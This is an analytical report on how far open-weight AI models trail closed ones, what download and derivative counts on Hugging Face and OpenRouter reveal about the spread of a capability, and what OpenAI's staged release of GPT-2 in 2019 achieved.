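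Within four days of DeepSeek's release, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had a small version working on an arithmetic game, for less than $30. Matching DeepSeek's scores was harder. In March, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a training system it had tested on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent for the same model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The team's first attempt with the published method scored 30 per cent. The team reached 50 per cent after finding several adjustments that DeepSeek hadn't described.

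Hugging Face's Open R1 project set out to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released. By late May it had a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matched one of DeepSeek's small versions of R1. Outsiders therefore took days to copy the method, two months to match one score on a mid-sized model and four months to match a small model across several tests. None of these projects rebuilt the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

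OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, but withheld its weights and training method. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1's scores on several benchmarks 4.3 months later, according to *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis by the team behind a coding benchmark called WeirdML. Open models took longer to become useful in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas open models from mid-2026 can do much of the coding that companies pay for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but R1 clearly wasn't a substitute for closed models in paid work, despite its benchmark scores.

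### How to calculate the lag

For language models, researchers can calculate the lag from published scores. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines it as

gap = D − T,

where D is the open model's release date and T is the first date on which any closed model had an equal or higher score. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had already reached 60.

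*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, using a related index designed for comparisons over time. The best open model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When its weights came out on 4 November 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best open model from the United States, was 177 days behind.

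The lag is shortest on the day an open model is released and grows by a day every day until a better one comes out, so release-day figures understate the average lag. If a new open model came out every 90 days and was always 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be about 109 days.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It finds that open models trail closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and an open model only had to beat the closed one in 5 per cent of these recalculations to count as having caught up. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the average lag is six months.

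The WeirdML team instead measures the lag separately for each benchmark, as the time between a closed model first reaching a score, such as 45 per cent, and an open model reaching the same score. This only works for scores that an open model has already reached, so it measures how long open models took to catch up in the past. Forecasters usually want to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model.

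The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. For closed models, that length doubles about every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 2.8.

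Extending a trend in the lag is as risky as extending a curve of downloads. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index, and the line reached zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't take this seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. Raschka's lag on 3 December was three months.

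### Different tests, different lags

The WeirdML team found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on eight private ones, whose questions are not publicly available. Developers can train a model, by accident or on purpose, on public test questions or very similar ones, which raises its score more than its underlying ability.

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found a larger difference for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with closed models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was about eight months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public.

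To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school testing that gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI converts θ into points, and each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus should succeed about three times in four.

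Some of the extra lag on private tests could come from the testing itself. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped its closed models. Testers also often run open models through outside hosting companies, to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. But CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware it set up itself, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores as a check, and still found an eight-month lag. Poor hosting is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

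Results also differ across benchmarks on whether the lag is shrinking. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The WeirdML team, which published its analysis before either Kimi model came out, found that the lag had grown since R1 on both public and private tests.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. On short tasks that test single skills, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it only matched one from almost seven months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put its successor,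 GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

A model can lead on one test and be far behind on another. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. In another test, the best models turned an average of 20 out of 41 software flaws into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none. For this reason, Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap between open and closed models as a single number.

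The poor result is consistent with the estimate of four to seven months. UK AISI saw an unusually large jump in closed models' hacking ability in April 2026, so an open model from June or July could match February's best closed models and still be far behind April's.

| Estimate from 2026 | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, May | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
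| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, May | Five fields, including hacking and mathematics | 8 months |
| UK AISI, July | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Several benchmarks combined | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

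CAISI's figure compares Chinese models with US ones, but the best open models are mostly Chinese. The figure is close to Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

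All these estimates start from the date a closed model became available to the public or to testers. If a company first uses a model privately for months, the true lag is longer.

### From data centre to home computer

The best open models are too large for an ordinary computer, so people wait longer still to run something comparable at home. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models, open or closed, from 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

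Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts a longer wait of about 18 months before one such card can run the equivalent of GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was more than three months behind GPT-5.4, so the total delay from closed model to home computer would be about 21 months. This is one speaker's forecast, but the wait could be longer because GLM-5.2 can do long programming tasks that the 2025 benchmarks didn't cover, and that ability may be harder to fit into a small model.

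However, people can rent the hardware instead of owning it. Cottier estimated that running BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, on rented machines for a day cost $240 in 2022. For people with a modest budget, the release of the weights therefore matters more than the release of a version that runs on home computers.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can shorten the lag by collecting a stronger model's answers and training its own model on them, a practice usually called distillation. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, only a way to query it, with or without permission. A model built this way is not a fully independent replication, because its developer had access to the original.

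DeepSeek distilled its own R1 by training smaller Qwen models on R1's answers. Distillation makes lags depend even more on the benchmark. The 7-billion-weight version nearly matched R1 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, scoring 92.8 per cent to R1's 97.3, but on the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond it scored 49.1 per cent to R1's 71.5.

Epoch AI thinks distillation might let a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing, though it calls the evidence patchy. Distilling R1 can be done with only about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models.

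The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's poor hacking results support the allegation against Moonshot, but the scores alone are weak evidence. A model trained on someone else's answers may do well only on the kinds of task those answers covered. However, a developer working independently would get the same pattern if it had concentrated on programming and neglected hacking.

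Distillation also means that the lags measured in 2026 depend partly on closed developers selling access to their best models. If a developer keeps a model to itself or offers it only to selected customers, rivals can't distill it and would probably take longer to catch up than the recent averages suggest.

### Why some results take longer

Computing power was the main obstacle for groups trying to match GPT-3. Cottier estimates that, for a typical project, computing cost 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. AlphaFold 3 took much less computing to train, which helps explain how a start-up and a university group could match it within months.

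Computing power still limits how quickly developers of open models can respond. Epoch estimates that the leading closed developers have about ten times as much computing power as many open and Chinese developers. Even if a rival knew a new method on the day it appeared, a training run might take three months, during which the leaders would keep improving. Epoch doubts that the gap between US and Chinese models will narrow much in the next two or three years, because of US limits on chip exports and US companies' spending on data centres.

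Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that papers leave out, was the second obstacle to matching GPT-3. Cottier estimates that a team with a $10 million computing budget needed about four people with two years of relevant experience between them. The DAPO team's first score of 30 shows what can happen when a group has the description but not the skill. Researchers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, and free software can supply some of it. Several groups trained their GPT-3-sized models with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's published program for splitting the work across thousands of chips.

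A developer that announces a result but withholds its code still gives away part of its lead, because knowing that something is possible may help rivals as much as knowing how to do it. Epoch compares this effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1, but several other laboratories had reasoning models within months. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers on GPT-3 and on how language models improve with size, another group would have needed about six months to make either discovery, with a likely range of one to 18 months.

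In Cottier's cases, publicity sped up reproduction the most, ahead of donated computing and free software. DeepMind was already interested in larger language models when the GPT-3 paper appeared, and it surpassed GPT-3 in seven months. Google had ample computing power but had paid less attention, and it took about 18 months. GPT-3, AlphaFold 3 and o1 were famous results that many capable groups wanted to match. An obscure result that is just as easy to reproduce could take far longer because nobody tries.

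## Do counts of derivatives show that a capability has spread?

A capability lag ends as soon as one other developer matches the original result, though thousands of people may then gain the ability, or only a few. Counts of downloads and derivatives of the model that caught up are a fair guide to its popularity, but much weaker evidence of how many people can do something they couldn't do before.

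### Where the measures agree

Lambert and Brand make the best case for trusting the counts. They compared Hugging Face downloads and new derivatives with the number of tokens that open models processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hosted models. All three measures rose sharply for Chinese developers. Their share of new derivatives rose from 10 to 70 per cent between November 2023 and February 2026, and their share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8 to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. Chinese models received about 62 per cent of the downloads that the tracked models gained in the year to March 2026.

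The same error is unlikely to explain why all three trends agree. Automated requests inflate download counts and mass uploads inflate derivative counts, but neither adds many tokens on OpenRouter.

Individual developers are harder to rank. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) adds up the tokens that OpenRouter processed for each developer's open models. The table lists these totals beside Lambert and Brand's download figures, which are from January 2026 for DeepSeek and Mistral and from March for the other two.

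| Model family | Lifetime downloads | OpenRouter tokens, November 2024 to November 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 942 million | 5.59 trillion |
| Llama | 476 million | 3.96 trillion |
| DeepSeek | 128 million | 14.37 trillion |
| Mistral | 124 million | 2.92 trillion |

Qwen had about seven times as many downloads as DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's models processed 2.6 times as many tokens. Model size probably explains much of this difference. DeepSeek has 47 per cent of downloads among models with more than 250 billion weights, while Qwen leads among those with fewer than 10 billion. Most people can't run DeepSeek's largest models themselves, so they pay a service to do it. People can run small Qwen models on their own computers, and nobody counts the tokens processed there.

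### Use without downloads, derivatives without use

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights, in December 2025. By January it had 27.2 per cent of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter, but no comparable share of Hugging Face downloads. An analyst who looked only at Hugging Face would have missed one of that month's most used open models.

Price was probably part of the reason. OpenRouter's *Xiaomi* lists a free version of the model, which OpenRouter planned to stop offering on 26 January. By June the model cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written, and it was due to leave the service on 17 June, according to OpenRouter's *MiMo-V2-Flash*. The January figure is therefore weak evidence that people had come to depend on the model. It is better evidence of access, since for some weeks OpenRouter's users could try a large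 model without buying hardware or paying for tokens.

Llama is the opposite case. Its recorded share of OpenRouter's open-model tokens peaked at 37.4 per cent in January 2025 and fell to zero by August, yet it still had 11 per cent of new derivatives the following February. The recorded zero overstates the fall, because OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data on only the ten most used open models each month, which left out any Llama model ranked lower.

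Both measures of Llama can be right, because they cover different users. A developer on OpenRouter can easily switch to a better model. Someone who has fine-tuned Llama for a particular job and runs it on a private server has more reason to keep using it, and that use does not appear in OpenRouter's data.

Token counts don't measure how many people use a model either. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) breaks down OpenRouter's traffic by application, attributing 17.4 billion tokens to Chub AI, a chat application, and 8.1 billion to Fraction AI, a platform where AI agents compete. A few busy applications can therefore greatly change a model's share of traffic. Ten thousand people who each ask one short question would add very few tokens by comparison.

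### What inflates the counts

Hugging Face offers publishers logs that let them work out how many different users requested downloads, but only for their own models and as an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan. Outsiders have only the public download totals.

Publishers can also change what the Hub counts. Software Mansion's *Function*, a documentation page for its app-building software, describes a command that raises the counter when an app fetches one of the company's models. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher whose real downloads didn't register describes adding a dummy configuration file whose downloads did. Both publishers may only have been making up for missed downloads, but the totals depend on how the publisher set up the files.

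Automated tests also inflate the totals of small models. Lambert and Brand suspect the effect is stronger for models with unusual architectures, because programmers may use one small model to check that their software works with every model of that architecture.

Repackaged copies have a similar effect on counts of derivatives. Conversions to GGUF, the format for running models on home computers, would make up about 19 per cent of Qwen's derivatives if Hugging Face included them all in its August total. The AI Wire reports that the number of repositories declaring the GGUF library grew by 464 per cent in seven months of 2026, compared with 16 per cent for Transformers, the library many developers use to run and train models.

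Coding agents, a newer source of traffic, search the Hub, train models and upload the results, so one person with an agent could publish many derivatives in a day. Hugging Face publishes each agent's share of users and of the requests that agents make through its Python library. In May 2026, Cursor's command-line agent had 7.0 per cent of the users and made 15.4 per cent of the requests, while Google's Antigravity had 6.8 per cent of the users and made 1.7 per cent of the requests. The average Cursor user generated nearly nine times as many of these requests as the average Antigravity user.

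*a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 GitHub repositories behind widely used software packages. The share of commits with declared AI involvement rose from 0.48 per cent in August 2025 to 5.32 per cent in July 2026. The true share is presumably higher, since programmers don't have to declare it. A rise in forks or commits may therefore mean that the same people are producing more with AI, rather than that more people have learned to use the code.

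### What the counts miss

One download can account for a great deal of use. In June 2026, one company hosted MiMo-V2-Flash for OpenRouter, which forwarded every request for the model to that company. The company needed to download the weights only once to serve everyone who used the model through OpenRouter.

Counts of derivatives leave out private fine-tunes and published ones with no declared parent model. A hospital that trains a model on patient records has good reason not to publish the result, and a company may regard its fine-tune as a trade secret.

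Raw download counts exaggerate the popularity of small models relative to large ones, because bots and tests mostly inflate the totals of small models, while shared hosting mostly hides the use of large ones. Collecting more data of the same kind won't correct this.

### How many models reach an application?

A model is more likely to give people a new ability if someone builds it into a program they can use. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, looked for such programs among Hugging Face's Spaces, which are demonstrations and small applications that run in a web browser. Their data from 3 February 2026 covers 2,556,240 models and 1,063,489 Spaces. They linked a model to a Space if the Space's list of models included it.

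Only 57,414 models, or 2.24 per cent, had a link to any Space. The top tenth of these models accounted for 79.8 per cent of all 667,817 links, an average of about 93 Spaces per model, compared with fewer than three for the rest. After 2022, more than 90 per cent of links joined a model and a Space from different accounts, so most were not publishers demonstrating their own work.

The number of derivatives was a good guide to whether a model was linked to a Space. The researchers gave each model a visibility score based on its downloads and likes, then looked at the top quarter. In this group, 6.31 per cent of models with no derivatives were linked to a Space, compared with 80.76 per cent of those with the most derivatives. This doesn't show that derivatives lead to applications, because a good model is likely to attract both.

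The match is far from exact, though. Google's Gemma-7B-it appeared in fewer Spaces than its downloads, likes and derivatives would predict, while the image generator SDXL-Turbo appeared in more. Image generators are easy to demonstrate in a browser, which may help explain the difference. Likes correlated more closely with Spaces than derivatives did, but they are no substitute for downloads. According to The AI Wire, only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded.

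Applications can also come long after a model's release. In later years, people increasingly built Hugging Face Spaces around models that were already one to three years old. A count taken soon after a release would miss these. The exact delay is uncertain because Hugging Face records when someone created a Space but not when they added the model to it.

The 2.24 per cent figure underestimates the share of models that people use in applications, because most Spaces don't list any models and the study leaves out private products and websites hosted elsewhere. A link is weak evidence of use, since a Space may have no visitors, and a page that compares 500 models could create 500 links. The total may also have changed since February, because the number of Spaces had reached 1.44 million by August, according to theCUBE Research.

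### The limit set by hardware

Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75 per cent of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had a total of 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from Nvidia, OpenAI, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Most downloads are therefore of models far smaller than the strongest open ones.

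The largest open models need far more hardware than small ones. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up at least 4 gigabytes, which fits on many home computers. The largest open model of 2026 in The AI Wire's summary has 2.78 trillion weights and would take up at least 1,390 gigabytes, enough to fill 58 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. People have made GGUF copies of models that large, and a program can keep some of the weights in ordinary memory or on disk, but the model then runs much more slowly, so having the file doesn't mean being able to use it for daily work.

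Hugging Face reports that the mean size of downloaded models rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. The typical download remained small, and a minority of very large ones pulled up the mean.

How much this matters depends on the task. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on medical questions. In a version of the test that used open models of known size for OpenAI and Qwen, the larger models led by an average of 7.2 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 10.9 points without the answer choices. Small models can thus look nearly as good in an easy format but fall further behind on tasks closer to real work. Downloads of small models are therefore relevant evidence that a capability has spread if small models do the task well, but almost no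 evidence if only the largest models can do it.

People can still use the largest models through a paid service. How many do so depends on prices, payment methods and the host's rules, which a count of derivatives does not measure.

### Harmful uses

For some harms, a few people matter more than the average user. Suppose everyone who gains a certain ability has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it for a serious attack, independently of the others. If n people have the ability, the chance of at least one attack is

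1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of an attack is then about 1 per cent for 10 people, 10 per cent for 100 and 63 per cent for 1,000. At 10,000 an attack is almost certain, and further spread mainly affects the number of attacks. A total that consists mostly of harmless users is little help in estimating this risk, which depends on who the few harmful users are and whether they could already have attacked some other way.

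Counts of derivatives are more informative about harms that grow with every use. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted publicly shared variants of image models that generate pictures of identifiable people. On Civitai, a hub for image models, they found 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity", with 14,908,183 downloads in total. The data runs from November 2022 to December 2024, and uploaders added almost 2,400 of the variants in the last month. In a separate sample of about 2,000 such variants from Civitai and Hugging Face, 96 per cent depicted women.

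The variants came from 2,804 accounts. One account uploaded 975 of them. Half of the accounts (1,397) uploaded only one each, which together made up 4 per cent of the variants. Banning a small number of accounts could therefore have removed a large share of the public supply, but not the copies that people had already downloaded.

These totals don't show how many offenders or victims there are, because one person may download many variants and one variant can produce any number of images. Hawkins and colleagues also couldn't count models that people shared privately.

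Civitai's removal of models of real people made later counts harder to interpret. The site deleted at least 50,000 of them after a policy change in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. By July, more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face under generic names, so a search for people's names would have missed them.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs for image models that advertise uses the hubs prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947 up to the end of May, of which 935 depicted real people. That figure is not comparable with the Oxford researchers' 34,439, because the 2026 search relied on 99 keywords, while the Oxford researchers collected everything with one tag, and Civitai deleted many models between the two counts. The 2026 total also counts each version and each copy on another hub separately.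 About 41 per cent of the models had copies on more than one hub, and 12 per cent were still available after a ban on their original platform.

### Counting people who can complete a task

Counting distinct users instead of events, as Hugging Face already does for coding agents, would be a modest improvement. Hugging Face could publish the number of different accounts or organisations that download each model, without naming them. That would remove repeated requests from the same account, though many downloads don't require an account. The count still wouldn't show what anyone could do with the files.

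A measure closer to capability starts from a task. Let cᵢ(τ, t) be the lowest cost at which actor i could complete task τ at time t, including computing, staff time and the effort of learning how. The spread of the capability at cost c is then

A(τ, c, t) = the number of actors for whom cᵢ(τ, t) ≤ c.

To estimate A, an analyst must first choose a task with a clear pass mark and find out which models can do it. For example, in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers evaluated how well models did tasks from the labour market, and the sample included open models with 8, 14, 32 and about 120 billion weights. If the 14-billion-weight model passes, it needs at least 7 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight, and a great many people have a suitable computer. If only the 120-billion-weight model passes, it needs at least 60 gigabytes, and far fewer people have a computer that can run it.

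People also need the skill to use suitable hardware, so the next step is to test whether they have it. Suppose researchers give 200 randomly chosen small firms the model, $500 and a week, and 30 of them (15 per cent) complete the task. In a country with 100,000 such firms, this suggests that about 15,000 could do the task at that cost, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10,000 to 20,000.

Some of those firms could have succeeded without the new model. To estimate how many, the researchers need a second group with the same money and time but only what was available before the release. If 20 of 200 firms in that group succeed, the release adds 5 percentage points to the success rate, or about 5,000 firms. With groups this small, the interval runs from slightly below zero to more than 11,000 firms. Narrowing it to about 2 percentage points either way would require about 2,100 firms in each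 group, which is expensive but possible for a capability that a government considers important.

Repeating the trial every few months would produce a diffusion curve for the ability itself. If a paid service cut its price, that curve could rise even though nobody had released a new derivative. It could also stay flat while people published thousands of derivatives.

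## What does releasing in stages gain?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but released only a smaller version with 124 million. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses OpenAI feared, including fake news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI also withheld the training data and training code. It expected some researchers to rebuild the model anyway, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would have time to discuss the consequences.

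OpenAI called the decision an experiment. That August, MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought it was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. The plan to publish progressively larger versions came only in May.

| Date in 2019 | What became public | Weights |
|---|---|---:|
| 14 February | Smallest GPT-2 | 124 million |
| May | Second GPT-2 | 355 million |
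| August | Third GPT-2 | 774 million |
| Later in August | OpenGPT-2, an outside replication | 1.5 billion |
| November | Full GPT-2 | 1.5 billion |

In May OpenAI reasoned that many groups could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding it would gain little. It also began sharing the larger models privately, and by August four research organisations were studying the full model.

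Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's writing. In one group, 72 per cent judged its articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked some of the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious. By November, Cornell had credibility scores for each size of the model. Readers gave the full model 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more willing to release it.

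The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but when machine-written posts are rare, most of the posts such a detector flags can be human-written. If GPT-2 wrote 1 per cent of a million posts, and the detector misclassified 5 per cent of both machine-written and human posts, it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones.

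When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far but couldn't know of every threat. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

### Students rebuild the model

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a full-size model that spring. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) estimates that this took 200 hours and €600 to €800, plus about a week on powerful hardware that Google lent for free. Leahy planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to, but then held them back. By then, according to *Addendum*, Leahy had tested the model and thought its writing less dangerous than that of OpenAI's smallest version, so its size alone would have been a very misleading guide to what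 it could do.

Other groups also withheld large models. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model by the August release. Hugging Face chose not to release a large model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington initially withheld the biggest versions of GROVER, their GPT-2-style model.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, published their replication of OpenAI's GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google donated. The team adapted GROVER's code and split text into tokens with the program OpenAI had published alongside its small models. OpenAI hadn't released its training data, so they collected their own from pages that Reddit users had linked to. On most tests, their model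 predicted text about as well as the original.

In 2023, after the dispute had ended, people were still downloading that substitute dataset, OpenWebText, close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

### How much use does a delay prevent?

Suppose a developer delays full release by T months, and someone else publishes an equivalent after R months. Everyone without special access waits for whichever comes first, so the effective delay is

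d = min(T, R).

Now suppose that use of the model grows after release until it levels off at K uses a month. (K is a monthly rate here, unlike the ceiling on total derivatives in the earlier curves.) A delay moves the whole growth curve d months later. If u(t) is the monthly use t months after release, then by a date H months after the original launch date, the delay has prevented

∫ u(t) dt, taken from H − d to H.

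As use levels off at K uses a month, the total prevented by a delay of d months approaches K × d, because each month of delay removes a month of use at that level. A steeper curve approaches the same total sooner. The table assumes a six-month delay and a level of 1,000 uses a month.

| Months after the original launch date | Prevented if use reaches 1,000 at once | Prevented if use climbs evenly to 1,000 over a year |
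|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| 12 | 6,000 | 4,500 |
| 18 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 24 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Delaying a release can prevent harm that people repeat every month, such as spam. But if 1,000 people each want to do something harmful once, a six-month delay only postpones the harm by six months, unless something else changes in the meantime.

For GPT-2, T was about nine months and R about six, so d was about six months. The last three months of the delay prevented little if OpenGPT-2 was as good as the original. The first six probably prevented little too, because K appears to have been small: OpenAI found almost no misuse of the versions it had published. This evidence can't rule out misuse that nobody noticed, or misuse that only the largest model would have made worthwhile.

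### Weaker copies and stronger defences

Real releases are less tidy. The public already had part of GPT-2's ability from the smaller versions. Let a be the share of K that people can already manage with whatever is public. Over several periods of length t₁, t₂ and so on, the use prevented is

K × [(1 − a₁)t₁ + (1 − a₂)t₂ + …].

Suppose the smallest GPT-2 allowed 20 per cent of the misuse that the full model would, the second 50 per cent and the third 90 per cent, and that each was the best public version for three months. Over the nine months, staging would then have prevented as much misuse as the full model would have allowed in 3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 4.2 months. These shares are invented, but the credibility scores suggest that the best version public by August had most of the full model's persuasiveness. If so, OpenGPT-2's release made less difference than the comparison of T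 with R implies.

A weak replica can leave the benefit of a staged release nearly unchanged, as Leahy's would have. A replica can also attract more use than the original, particularly when the original is available only through a monitored service. UK AISI found that a long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, which got equally far.

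Early stages can also shorten R, the time until someone replicates the model. Gokaslan and colleagues needed OpenAI's published token splitter less than they needed the code for GROVER, whose developer was also withholding its largest model. Several cautious partial releases can therefore together provide most of what a replicator needs. If complete secrecy would have kept GPT-2 unreplicated for eight months instead of six, releasing it in stages shortened the delay by two months.

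Defences improved during a delay can eventually prevent more misuse than the delay itself. Suppose a six-month delay gives defenders time to cut misuse permanently from 1,000 to 900 cases a month. The delay prevents 6,000 cases. The better defences prevent another 100 a month, which matches the delay's total after five years and exceeds it from then on. But an improvement counts in favour of the delay only if people would not have made it just as soon after an immediate release. GPT-2's detector is a doubtful example, because training on the largest model's text made detection more reliable, and OpenAI gave easier detection as a reason for publishing that model.

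### Between open and closed

A developer can choose how much access to give, as well as when to publish the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The right-hand column below adds whether the developer can later withdraw access.

| Level | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | Outsiders never had it |
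| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 in 2019 | Not the weights already published |
| Hosted, through a website or app | Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud or programming interface | GPT-3 at launch | Yes |
| Downloadable | OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open, with data and code | BLOOM | No |

A staged release moves through the other levels over time. OpenAI offered its image generator DALL·E 2 first as a hosted service and seven months later through a programming interface, which let developers build it into their own software. Moving in that direction gives outsiders more to study and the developer less control. With a hosted model, the company can see what each user does, limit their usage and ban them.

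Giving the weights to approved people is the least secure arrangement, because they can pass the files on. Stability AI intended to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted version appeared. In the terms used above, a leak is a replication with a very small R and no loss of quality. Solaiman still thinks such restrictions have some value because they make sharing harder. Serious research on a model's social effects takes, by Solaiman's estimate, at least weeks and sometimes years, so 12 days would rarely be enough.

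### Is the time worth its cost?

Delay also postpones good uses, and the same arithmetic applies to them. By this formula, waiting is a loss if each month of general use does more good than harm, and never releasing the model is best if it does more harm than good, so staging makes most sense when something useful happens during the wait.

According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The case for staging is strongest where a defence exists and will last. For example, a programmer who repairs a flaw before attackers can find it blocks that attack permanently.

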